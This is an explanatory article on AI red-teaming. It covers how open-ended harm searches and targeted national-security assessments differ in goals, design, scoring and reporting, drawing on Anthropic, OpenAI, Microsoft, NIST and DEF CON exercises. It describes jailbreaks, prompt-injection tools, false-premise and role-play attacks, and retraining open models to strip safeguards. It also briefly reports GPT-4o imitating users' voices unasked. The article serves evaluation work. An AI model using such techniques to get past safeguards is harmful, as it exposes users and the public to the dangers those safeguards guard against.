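# The Objectives of AI Red-Teaming: Open-Ended Harm Discovery and Targeted National-Security Assessment

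## What is AI red-teaming, and what can an exercise be for?

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developers and others can understand its weaknesses. The system is usually a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives red-teaming a broad scope that covers vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

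Testers red-team AI models with very different goals. In an open-ended search, they look for any harmful behaviour, without a fixed list of hazards. In a targeted assessment, they try to answer one defined question about one hazard, such as whether a model helps a novice with a stage of weapon-making. Both activities are called red-teaming, which causes a good deal of confusion about their results.

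### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, followed the same convention during the Cold War, when it ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) brought red teams into computer security, where they attacked classified systems to find vulnerabilities before an enemy did.

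Eligible Receiver 97, a US Defense Department exercise of June 1997, is the best-known case. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. According to Security Magazine, the attack on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities was a tabletop game, but the intrusion into US Pacific Command's computers was real. The team seriously degraded military command and control using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Its targeting chief, Keith Abernethy, said afterwards that it had played only about 30 per cent of what it could have. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command, an ancestor of US Cyber Command.

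That exercise had named enemies and a fixed objective, and its result was hard to dispute because the team either got into the network or did not. It also exposed a largely nontechnical problem. A Marine general's notes describe how hard it was to tell a crime from a directed attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

AI developers quickly borrowed the term "red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew it. By August 2023, thousands of people had signed up to attack eight language models in a competition co-hosted by the White House at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a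 maths problem or to give away a fake credit card number. Contestants could do this by typing to the models, without breaking into any computer system.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. They include training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. CSET thought the popular view of AI red-teaming as a hunt for jailbreaks was too narrow, because an attacker can also steal a model or poison its training data. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly attack finished products, whereas a red team should challenge a plan before anyone builds it. This seems fair as a point about the history of the term, but it doesn't settle how useful it is to attack a finished product.

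### The 2023 definition

President Joe Biden gave the practice an official definition on 30 October 2023. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the term covers any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Testers often work under controlled conditions and alongside the system's developers. Dedicated teams with adversarial methods do most of it, and the examples of what they might find run from discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour to the risks of misuse. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the core sentence survives in a glossary entry, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.)

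The phrase "flaws and vulnerabilities" leaves open what counts as a flaw. A flaw is a departure from what somebody wanted, and the definition doesn't specify who that is or what they wanted. A chatbot that produces slurs but gives no useful information about nerve agents would fail a test for offensive language and pass a test for chemical weapons risk. Similarly, a university may value a fluent answer about laboratory technique that a weapons analyst would see as a warning sign.

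Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the definition does not say which behaviours to look for, who should take part and with what resources, how to report the findings, or whether red-teaming is enough on its own. The goals of six exercises they examined ranged from national-security risk to "harmful" behaviour in general, and the general kind was more common. Other US government wording does not settle these questions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *AI Red Teaming* treats red-teaming as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which on a literal reading excludes a developer's own red team. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the 2023 order did not strictly require adversarial methods.

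A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what system and resources, by what route and with what result. The rest of a red-teaming exercise should follow from it. If organisers don't write one, the instructions to testers take its place by default. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to one named risk with its own list of subcategories. Some did not state what would count as harmful.

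Scores inherit the same gap. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce the behaviour the testers were seeking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, spell out what lies behind it. Their version of a threat model has three parts: a criterion *s* that marks each response as a success (1) or a failure (0), a distribution *D* of the harmful requests under study, and a set of conditions *C*, such as the attacker's resources and information. Together these determine a true probability of success, α. Testers never observe α. They make *n* attempts, let a human or automated judge *J* stand in for the criterion, and report

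ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the model's response to request Pᵢ. Two such rates support a comparison only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own. Often one or the other fails. Suppose every attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. A team that makes one attempt per request will report about 2 per cent. A team that makes fifty, and counts a request as broken if any of them works, will report about 64 per cent for the same model and the same attack.

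### Benchmarks and capability elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so evaluators can run it cheaply and compare models on the same questions. Red-teamers instead choose the next question based on the last answer.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which NIST tried both methods on the same seven applications from five organisations, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous content. In one scenario, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, with spoilers representing private, proprietary or dangerous material. The fixed test consisted of three prepared prompts, including one asking for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers past a certain episode. The red-teamers' instructions, which NIST (2025) printed in full, were to make the application either reveal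 spoilers or withhold harmless information. A third group of testers just tried to learn about a series without seeing spoilers.

In the example scores, which use the annotators' labels alone and a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one spoiler application scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 3.75 under red-teaming. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on its eight fixed prompts but 3.74 under red-teaming. These are pilot results and should not be given much weight, but they are evidence against treating red-teaming as simply a harsher benchmark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

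Capability elicitation is easy to mistake for red-teaming. It means drawing out the most a model can do, often with its safeguards removed or reduced. Ten governments and similar bodies, including the European Union, distinguish the two in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The report treats elicitation as part of measuring capability, and red-team testing as a separate activity. It also separates out human uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI with people who have, say, only internet search. But after a workshop with academics, officials and companies, CSET (2025) reported that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably.

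A refusal is a result in a safeguard test, but an obstruction in a capability test because it hides what the model could have done. An evaluator measuring capability will therefore reword the request or ask for a version of the model without safeguards. Similarly, a jailbreak is a finding in a safeguard test and a tool in a capability test. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have extensive dangerous knowledge, while one that complies easily may have little. CSET suggested that safeguard tests should perhaps always include a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. Targeted assessments often need evidence of both safeguards and capability, which is probably one reason people keep conflating the terms.

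### Five aims

An exercise can serve any of at least five aims.

1. Discovering unknown harms. In its first research on the subject, in mid-2022, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked crowdworkers to use their own judgement about what to attack and gave them no specific threats.
2. Testing safeguards. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, describes competitions to devise new attacks as a way to assess how secure AI systems are (NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*).
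3. Measuring a dangerous capability. In Anthropic's 2023 biology project, specialists tested whether a model could supply harmful biological information.
4. Informing a release decision. A developer can commit itself in advance to withholding a model that shows a certain ability until stronger protection is in place, and then test for that ability.
5. Giving the public a say, or grounds for trust. The DEF CON competition let people with no technical background probe systems that they would otherwise only have used.

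Who runs the exercise tends to determine which aim takes priority. CSET observed that a company with a product to sell worries about false outputs and banned content, while a national-security organisation cares mostly about society-wide harm. The aim also affects what individual testers do. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming at work, described receiving a list of keywords and discussing nothing beyond it. Keeping to a list is a poor way to find new weak points, though it may be a sensible way to check known ones.

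There is little early evidence on how red-teaming affects release decisions. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 found problematic behaviour, but none ended in a decision not to release the model. Six public cases cannot prove that the testing had no effect, and the developers did propose or make repairs. One proposed explanation is that internal teams have conflicting interests when deciding whether to block their employer's launch, while external teams that might recommend a block usually have no power to impose one.

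Building trust is a difficult aim for red-teaming, which can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. CSET noted that audiences often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. A public event can be worthwhile as education or as a channel for complaints even if it doesn't support that promise.

One exercise can serve more than one aim if the organisers plan for it. NIST's red-teamers had a narrow task, but they were asked in a questionnaire afterwards whether anything harmful had come up outside the scenario. Asking this takes little effort and allows a little discovery within a directed test.

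### Anthropic's 2024 list

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) grouped the methods the company had tried under four headings. The grouping is a useful overview of the field at the time.

| Heading | Method | What testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific, expert | Policy vulnerability testing | Worked with outside specialists on topics such as child safety and election integrity |
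| Domain-specific, expert | Frontier-threats testing | Probed national-security risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI |
| Domain-specific, expert | Multilingual and multicultural testing | Worked in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on topics relevant to Singapore |
| Language models as testers | Automated red-teaming | Had one model generate attacks, then trained a model to resist them |
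| New modalities | Multimodal testing | Tried harmful images as well as text |
| Open-ended, general | Crowdsourced testing | Chose their own attacks, as paid crowdworkers |
| Open-ended, general | Community testing | Attacked several companies' models at a public event |

Only the first and last headings describe goals. The middle two describe methods, which can serve either goal. An automated attacker, for example, can search for any kind of harm or for a specific one. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2024, because 190 of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues used automated methods. The multilingual project is also an odd fit for the domain-specific group, since it narrowed the language and culture more than the kind of harm.

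Anthropic also described how to turn improvised probing into an automated test. Specialists write down a threat model and start probing the system. As they learn what works, they standardise their inputs, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations for the automated test. The company had done this for national-security risks and election integrity. The resulting test is close to a benchmark. It covers many more wordings of the harms that the specialists had in mind at the start, but people still have to look for harms that none of the specialists thought of.

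## How does the goal shape the design of an exercise?

A red-teaming exercise should start from a decision somebody has to make, such as whether to release a model or which of its faults to fix first. The decision raises a question, and the question determines whose behaviour the testers should imitate. The organisers can then work out which version of the system to test, who should test it, what instructions and tools the testers need, how to score the results, when to stop and what to report. Each choice limits the ones after it, so vagueness at the start causes problems at every later step.

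When Feffer and colleagues compared red-teaming exercises in 2024, they found differences in the purpose, the system under test, the setting (testers, resources and methods) and the decisions that followed. The purpose was often vague, and some work that companies described as red-teaming was mostly open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do. They therefore drew up questions for organisers to consider well before any testing, including whether the exercise aims to illustrate a handful of weaknesses, find a broad range of them or assess the risk of one in particular, and how much of that risk is acceptable.

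### From the decision to the threat model

OpenAI's plan to release gpt-oss as a model that anyone could download and modify determined what it tested for, which version it tested, and how outsiders could usefully contribute. Refusal training offers limited protection when outsiders can retrain the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the main question was whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach a dangerous level of ability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. To find out, OpenAI had to do that retraining itself. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Their comments led it to change the retraining process.

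OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims an evaluation can support into three kinds. A claim about capability needs a set-up that draws out the strongest performance a capable user could credibly get. A claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary. A claim that one model outperforms another needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. These requirements can conflict, because tailoring the tools to one model gives a better estimate of what it can do but makes the comparison with another model unfair.

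The threat model comes next. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest anchoring each area of testing in a short question: risks of what, to whom, and posed by whom or what? Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, uses a more detailed scheme. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, call it an ontology, meaning a fixed set of categories for describing a problem. It has five main parts:

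- the system, which is the model or application under test;
- the actor, the person whom the testers imitate;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, from the broad stages of an attack down to the steps for reproducing it;
- the weakness that makes the failure possible;
- the impact, such as a data leak or harmful content.

The team starts its planning with impact, the last element in the scheme, and works backwards through the ways somebody could cause the harm. In its experience, this is more likely to produce findings connected to real-world risks than starting from an attack. The planners consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test. Even a modest model can do serious damage in some settings, and the same model is far riskier when summarising patient records than when helping someone write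 fiction.

The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's team once tested an image generator for gender bias, with an average user as the actor. The testers wrote prompts about people in common situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss would have proved very little, so this goal required repetition and counting. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes. The test didn't require a jailbreak, and a team that thought only about attackers would probably have missed the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

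Computer-security teams agree written rules of engagement in advance with the organisation that owns the system. These rules fix the scope, the threat model and the limits on what the team may do. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming, none of which reported this stage. They criticise jailbreak research in particular for leaving its threat model implicit and for ignoring whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. The count may exaggerate the problem, since academics who attack a public model often have no host organisation to negotiate with, but the web-search objection applies regardless of who runs the test.

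### Which version of the system?

A product usually adds filters, monitoring and other software to the model inside it, so the two can behave very differently. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access that OpenAI can give to outside testers:

1. A model without safeguards reveals the underlying risks early and leaves room for unexpected discoveries. But it behaves unlike anything that will reach the public, and the results may be obsolete by the time of release.
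2. A model with some safeguards lets testers examine its refusals.
3. A pre-release version with safeguards both in the model and around it allows a fuller test, though it may lack the account enforcement and detection of the live service.
4. The released product has every protection in place, but by then the public has access too.

A capability test needs a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. A model that has not yet had its later training also lacks safeguards, but it often doesn't show the model's full ability because it is harder to use and less helpful. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready, or nearly ready, for the public, and it provides deeper access when the question requires it. For GPT-5, organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested versions both with and without safeguards.

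### Testers and their instructions

Ahmad and colleagues list four reasons for bringing in outside testers: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and provide an independent view. The choice of testers depends on which reason matters most and on the system being tested. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misinformation and biased images. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, since they have seen early results, and the outside testers then refine or widen the list.

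According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers tested GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. They came from 29 countries, spoke a total of 45 languages, and worked for several months on versions at different stages of training and safety work. Red-teaming of the speech feature revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A fixed list of hazards could easily have omitted this behavior, which is a good argument for a varied group of testers when the goal is discovery, though variety is less useful for checking whether a particular piece of chemistry is correct.

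Time matters as well as expertise. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Some crowdworkers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues noted that nobody had given a large crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, an approach that might remove the incentive to pick easy targets. Specialists would still have to evaluate what the crowd found.

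Poor instructions can cancel the benefit of choosing testers carefully. OpenAI often gives exploratory teams open-ended instructions, whereas structured tests may specify the domains, threat models and format for reporting findings. Open-ended instructions avoid steering testers towards the organisers' existing concerns, but they can also produce findings with little relevance to real use.

In 2026, Feffer and colleagues measured how much the wording of an exercise's instructions matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each one to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An AI attacker used each set to produce 100 attacks on each of five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time with the broadest wording, 16.1 per cent with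 the intermediate wording and 17.3 per cent with the most specific.

Some differences were larger than these averages show. On one heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named a specific weapon-related task. For psychological harm, the most specific wording worked best. Across the whole experiment, switching the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching the model under attack. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7 against 14.4 per cent) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1 against 18.7 per cent). These last two comparisons are less reliable because the examples and definitions were tied to particular templates.

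An AI attacker may not respond to wording as people do, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to human teams. Broad wording produced the higher rate, but it isn't necessarily the better way to study a specific hazard, since an attacker with more freedom can drift towards something easier. A firmer conclusion is that much of an exercise's coverage, the share of possible harms, users and situations it has examined, depends on what the organisers write before testing starts.

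### Tools with a threat model built in

In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET found 18 that could run tests directly on a model and five that helped testers in other ways, such as generating prompts. Each tool has a threat model built in, because its data, formats, automation and interface make some tests easy and others impossible. CSET compares this to a bank hiring people to try to break into its vault. Lockpicks and rope would help them test the building, while personnel files would help them test whether an employee could be talked into opening the door.

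Red-teaming tools range from convenient to flexible. Benchmark-style tools such as NVIDIA's Garak are at the convenient end. They run a ready-made set of tests around a fixed threat model, which for Garak centres on prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides the model's existing instructions. Such tools can run many tests and may calculate an attack success rate, but they may not be able to assess a conversation over several turns. They also go out of date unless a developer keeps adding new attacks, and many have no active developer.

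Evaluation harnesses are among the more flexible tools. CSET's main example is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. It supports many kinds of test, but the red team has to supply the data and write the code. A team that cannot program is largely limited to the threat model the tool's developer had in mind. This could well happen to a group of biologists or child-protection workers, so the organisers may need to add a programmer or build a simpler interface. The interface also influences how testers work. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a ChatGPT-like window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers testers into specific tasks.

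More than half of the surveyed tools used AI to score the answers. None provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

### Scoring

When the goal is discovery, one clear example of a failure can be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". The exercise doesn't need to measure a success rate, but somebody still has to decide whether the example is harmful, and people can disagree about that. In a 2024 survey of 104 research papers, Feffer and colleagues classed 69 as dealing only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. They classed just 19 as dealing only with risks they thought nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information.

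Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attack Atlas* that the same question about making a bomb may be malicious when put to a general chatbot but relevant to a defence organisation's own system. They also object to counting every compliant answer as a successful attack, because a model that responds to a request for malware with nonsensical code may fail a jailbreak test but poses no real threat. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models are adequate judges of simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, where Microsoft's team has turned to specialists.

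A measurement also needs a counting rule that fits the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method had an 89 per cent success rate and another had 31 per cent. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the second generated only one. The extra attempts alone could account for much of the gap, so the two rates cannot show which method is better. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if the real attacker can easily keep trying, but counting a single attempt may be fairer if the service would suspend the attacker's account.

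The judge can distort a comparison even when the counting rule is the same. With α again as the true probability of success, the expected score is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose α is 0.5 for two chatbots. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first will give it an average score of 60 per cent. If the same judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, that chatbot will score 46 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, and the chatbots are equally safe, but one looks clearly worse.

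### When to stop, and what to report

Rawat and colleagues complain that academic red-teaming often ends as soon as one attack works. Stopping there makes sense if the aim is to prove that a weakness exists, but a company that already expects some attacks to succeed needs to keep testing to learn how likely and how serious they are. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Other limits included a fixed number of queries and a rule for stopping once the results had stabilized.

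Stopping early is a particular problem in capability tests. In one UK AISI test of cyberattack skills, cited by OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent (tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends reporting it as one. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

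The goal also affects the final report. After an open-ended campaign, OpenAI's staff must determine whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misinformation, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. The company then used some of the testers' prompts to develop narrower, automated tests.

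OpenAI wants reports on capability and safeguard tests to state the claim, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Feffer and colleagues (2024) recommend that reports on any exercise state the resources it used, whether it met the goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. They also advise naming significant risks that the team knowingly left untested. That seems especially important for a broad search, because readers might otherwise assume that "anything harmful" included the harm they care about.

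### One chatbot under two briefs

A company about to release a general-purpose chatbot could commission either of the following exercises to test it, but the two would need different designs.

| Choice | "Find anything harmful" | "Does it help a novice with one defined dangerous task?" |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to repair before release | Whether the model needs stronger protection before release |
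| Question | In what ways could the chatbot hurt its users or other people? | Does a novice get further with the chatbot than without it? |
| Threat model | Many actors, including users who mean no harm | One motivated novice with limited time and ordinary resources |
| Version | The nearly finished product, with its filters | A helpful-only model for capability, then the full product for safeguards |
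| Testers | People of varied professions, languages and backgrounds | Novices to attempt a safe substitute for the task, and specialists to judge their work |
| Instructions | Explore freely, record anything worrying, then try something different | Keep to the task and follow the same rules as everyone else |
| Tools | The customers' chat window, plus software for varying promising prompts | Identical access for each participant, complete logs and a comparison group without the chatbot |
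| Scoring | Kind and severity of each distinct failure | Correctness at each stage, against a key that specialists wrote beforehand |
| Stopping rule | New kinds of failure become rare, or the money runs out | The planned number of participants have used their allotted time |
| Report | A catalogue of failures and a list of untested areas | The difference between the groups, its uncertainty and the conditions of the test |

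Practical limits can force a compromise in almost any row. Recruiting novices is slow, for example, so a company may ask experts to estimate how a novice would fare. In a similar exercise for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had biology specialists try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a less experienced person. OpenAI calls this expert probing and keeps it separate from red-teaming, a term it reserves here for stress-testing safeguards. The specialists' judgement is useful evidence, but an expert may not notice where a novice would get stuck.

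### Using one design to answer the other question

If the company runs only the broad exercise and nobody gets useful help with the dangerous task, that is very weak evidence that the chatbot cannot help a novice. Most of the testers would have been looking for other things, and few would have known enough to pursue the task or recognise a correct answer. The filters may also be hiding knowledge that a later jailbreak would expose. Another month of testing wouldn't help much if the testers spent it on other harms.

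A false alarm is just as possible. One tester might get a fluent, frightening answer about the task that the scorers count as a serious failure, even though it is wrong, too incomplete for a novice to use, or no better than a web search. Such an answer would be a good reason to commission the targeted assessment, but weak evidence of what that assessment would find.

Suppose the company runs only the targeted assessment, finds no benefit to novices and announces that its chatbot has passed red-teaming. The participants were told to keep to one task, and the specialists scored only that task, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot treats a user in despair or whether it gives worse answers in Tamil than in English. Running a general harm test on the same helpful-only model would not fill this gap. That model answers harmful requests by design, so its poor score would reveal little about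 the product that customers will use.

Testing the wrong version can also spoil the targeted assessment. If the novices receive the finished product, its refusals will hide part of the model's ability, and the company may decide it doesn't need the safeguards that caused those refusals. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were compromised by refusals, which would at least let a reader notice the mistake.

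An analyst can fix some of these errors afterwards with a full record of every attempt, for example by measuring success on single tries instead of the best of fifty, or by asking a specialist to rescore the answers. But such records are often missing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers defined their success rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

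## How does an open-ended search for harms work, and what has it found?

An open-ended search may find a harm that nobody had listed, or only a new way to produce a known one. Developers need to know about both, but finding unlisted harms is the main reason to give testers freedom. Exercises that look open-ended vary considerably in how much freedom they give.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's first crowdworker study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), gave workers more freedom than most such studies do. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States, nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers suggested a few topics but did not define harm.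 They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation.

Workers began by writing a short description of the attack they planned. After each message, the screen showed two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to get a harmful reply. It also produced pairs of better and worse answers, which Anthropic used to train a model that scores harmlessness. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

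Workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each size came in four types:

- a plain model with no safety measure;
- a prompted model, which started from 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a rejection-sampling model, which generated 16 replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful;
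- a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which training had pushed towards replies that score well.

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often worked by making the model evasive. The prompted model did no better than the plain one, which surprised them because the same prompt had made models less toxic in their earlier tests with fixed questions. This is a good reason to have people attack a model even when it scores well on benchmarks.

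The workers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks in the last group succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. All five topics were already familiar in 2022. A map of the whole dataset contained some surprises, including a small cluster of clever attempts to draw out misinformation and another about cruelty to animals. The tag "Other" was also common, even though the researchers had built the topic list partly from the 100 most harmful conversations in the same dataset.

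Three reviewers also rated the success of each attack in the sample. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With the original worker included, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the worker raised the second figure to 0.55. People who read the same transcript often disagreed about whether anything bad had happened, so the 35 per cent success rate depends heavily on who was judging.

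The search also had large gaps. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic paid by the set of conversations, so some of them worked faster to earn more, reusing a template and changing one word at a time. Others asked for weapon or drug instructions, and the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell if the answers were correct. In nearly 39,000 attempts, nobody tried to get harmful computer code, apparently because nobody thought of it, although the models had been trained partly on Python programs. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they preferred not to steer people. Anthropic's staff also informally discovered an effective kind of role-play attack that was missing from the dataset. An open brief allows testers to report anything they think of, but the data does not show how many other areas of harm they missed.

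### The DEF CON challenges

The DEF CON contest of August 2023 had far more testers but a less open brief. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges. Besides the maths and credit card tasks, these included getting a model to invent a law or excuse human rights violations. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, contestants had 50 minutes each, the challenges appeared in random order, and independent judges awarded the points. A few challenges let contestants choose the harm. In one, they had to get any harmful response without using the techniques on a handout.

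ITPro Today reported from the organisers' later analysis that contestants succeeded most often at eliciting faulty maths (76 per cent of submitted attempts) and made-up geography (61 per cent). They succeeded least often at getting a model to excuse human rights violations (20 per cent) or to call one group of people less valuable than another (24 per cent). A well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 tries. False premises worked much better. When one contestant asked a question that assumed Qatar was the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, though Qatar has none on anything like that scale.

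According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), people talk to chatbots conversationally and mention their opinions and personal details, which resembles how a hacker manipulates a person. An innocent user can therefore lead a model into a false answer by accident. False answers were already on the organisers' list, but this accidental route to them was new and probably the event's most useful discovery.

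Contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42 per cent of submissions (the slides give 45.39 per cent) but only about 15 per cent of conversations. Contestants submitted a conversation when they thought they had won, so the 76 per cent success rate for maths measures how often judges agreed with them, not how often chatbots make mistakes in maths.

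The contest results could not be used to rank the companies' models either. The dataset did not include company names, and some companies had entered research models with little safety training while others entered products with extra layers of protection. Participants' attention was also uneven, with 2,350 conversations for the credit card challenge and 191 for "overcorrection", where a model treats similar requests about majority and minority groups inconsistently.

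The next year's event came closer to an open search. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) described it as less flashy and more procedural. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people took part and filed 200 reports. Instead of working from a list of harms, they could report any behaviour outside the developer's stated intent for the model. This rule lets testers report problems that nobody foresaw, but it works badly if the stated intent is vague or permits something harmful.

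### Steering testers with generated instructions

Google DeepMind's STAR method deliberately gives testers less freedom. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, wanted to stop testers from drifting towards easy attacks and leaving blind spots elsewhere. STAR generates fresh instructions for every conversation by filling in a template, mostly at random. The template has up to five parts:

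- a rule from the developer's safety policy for the tester to break;
- how hard to push (low, medium or high);
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the tester chooses before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, by race, gender or both.

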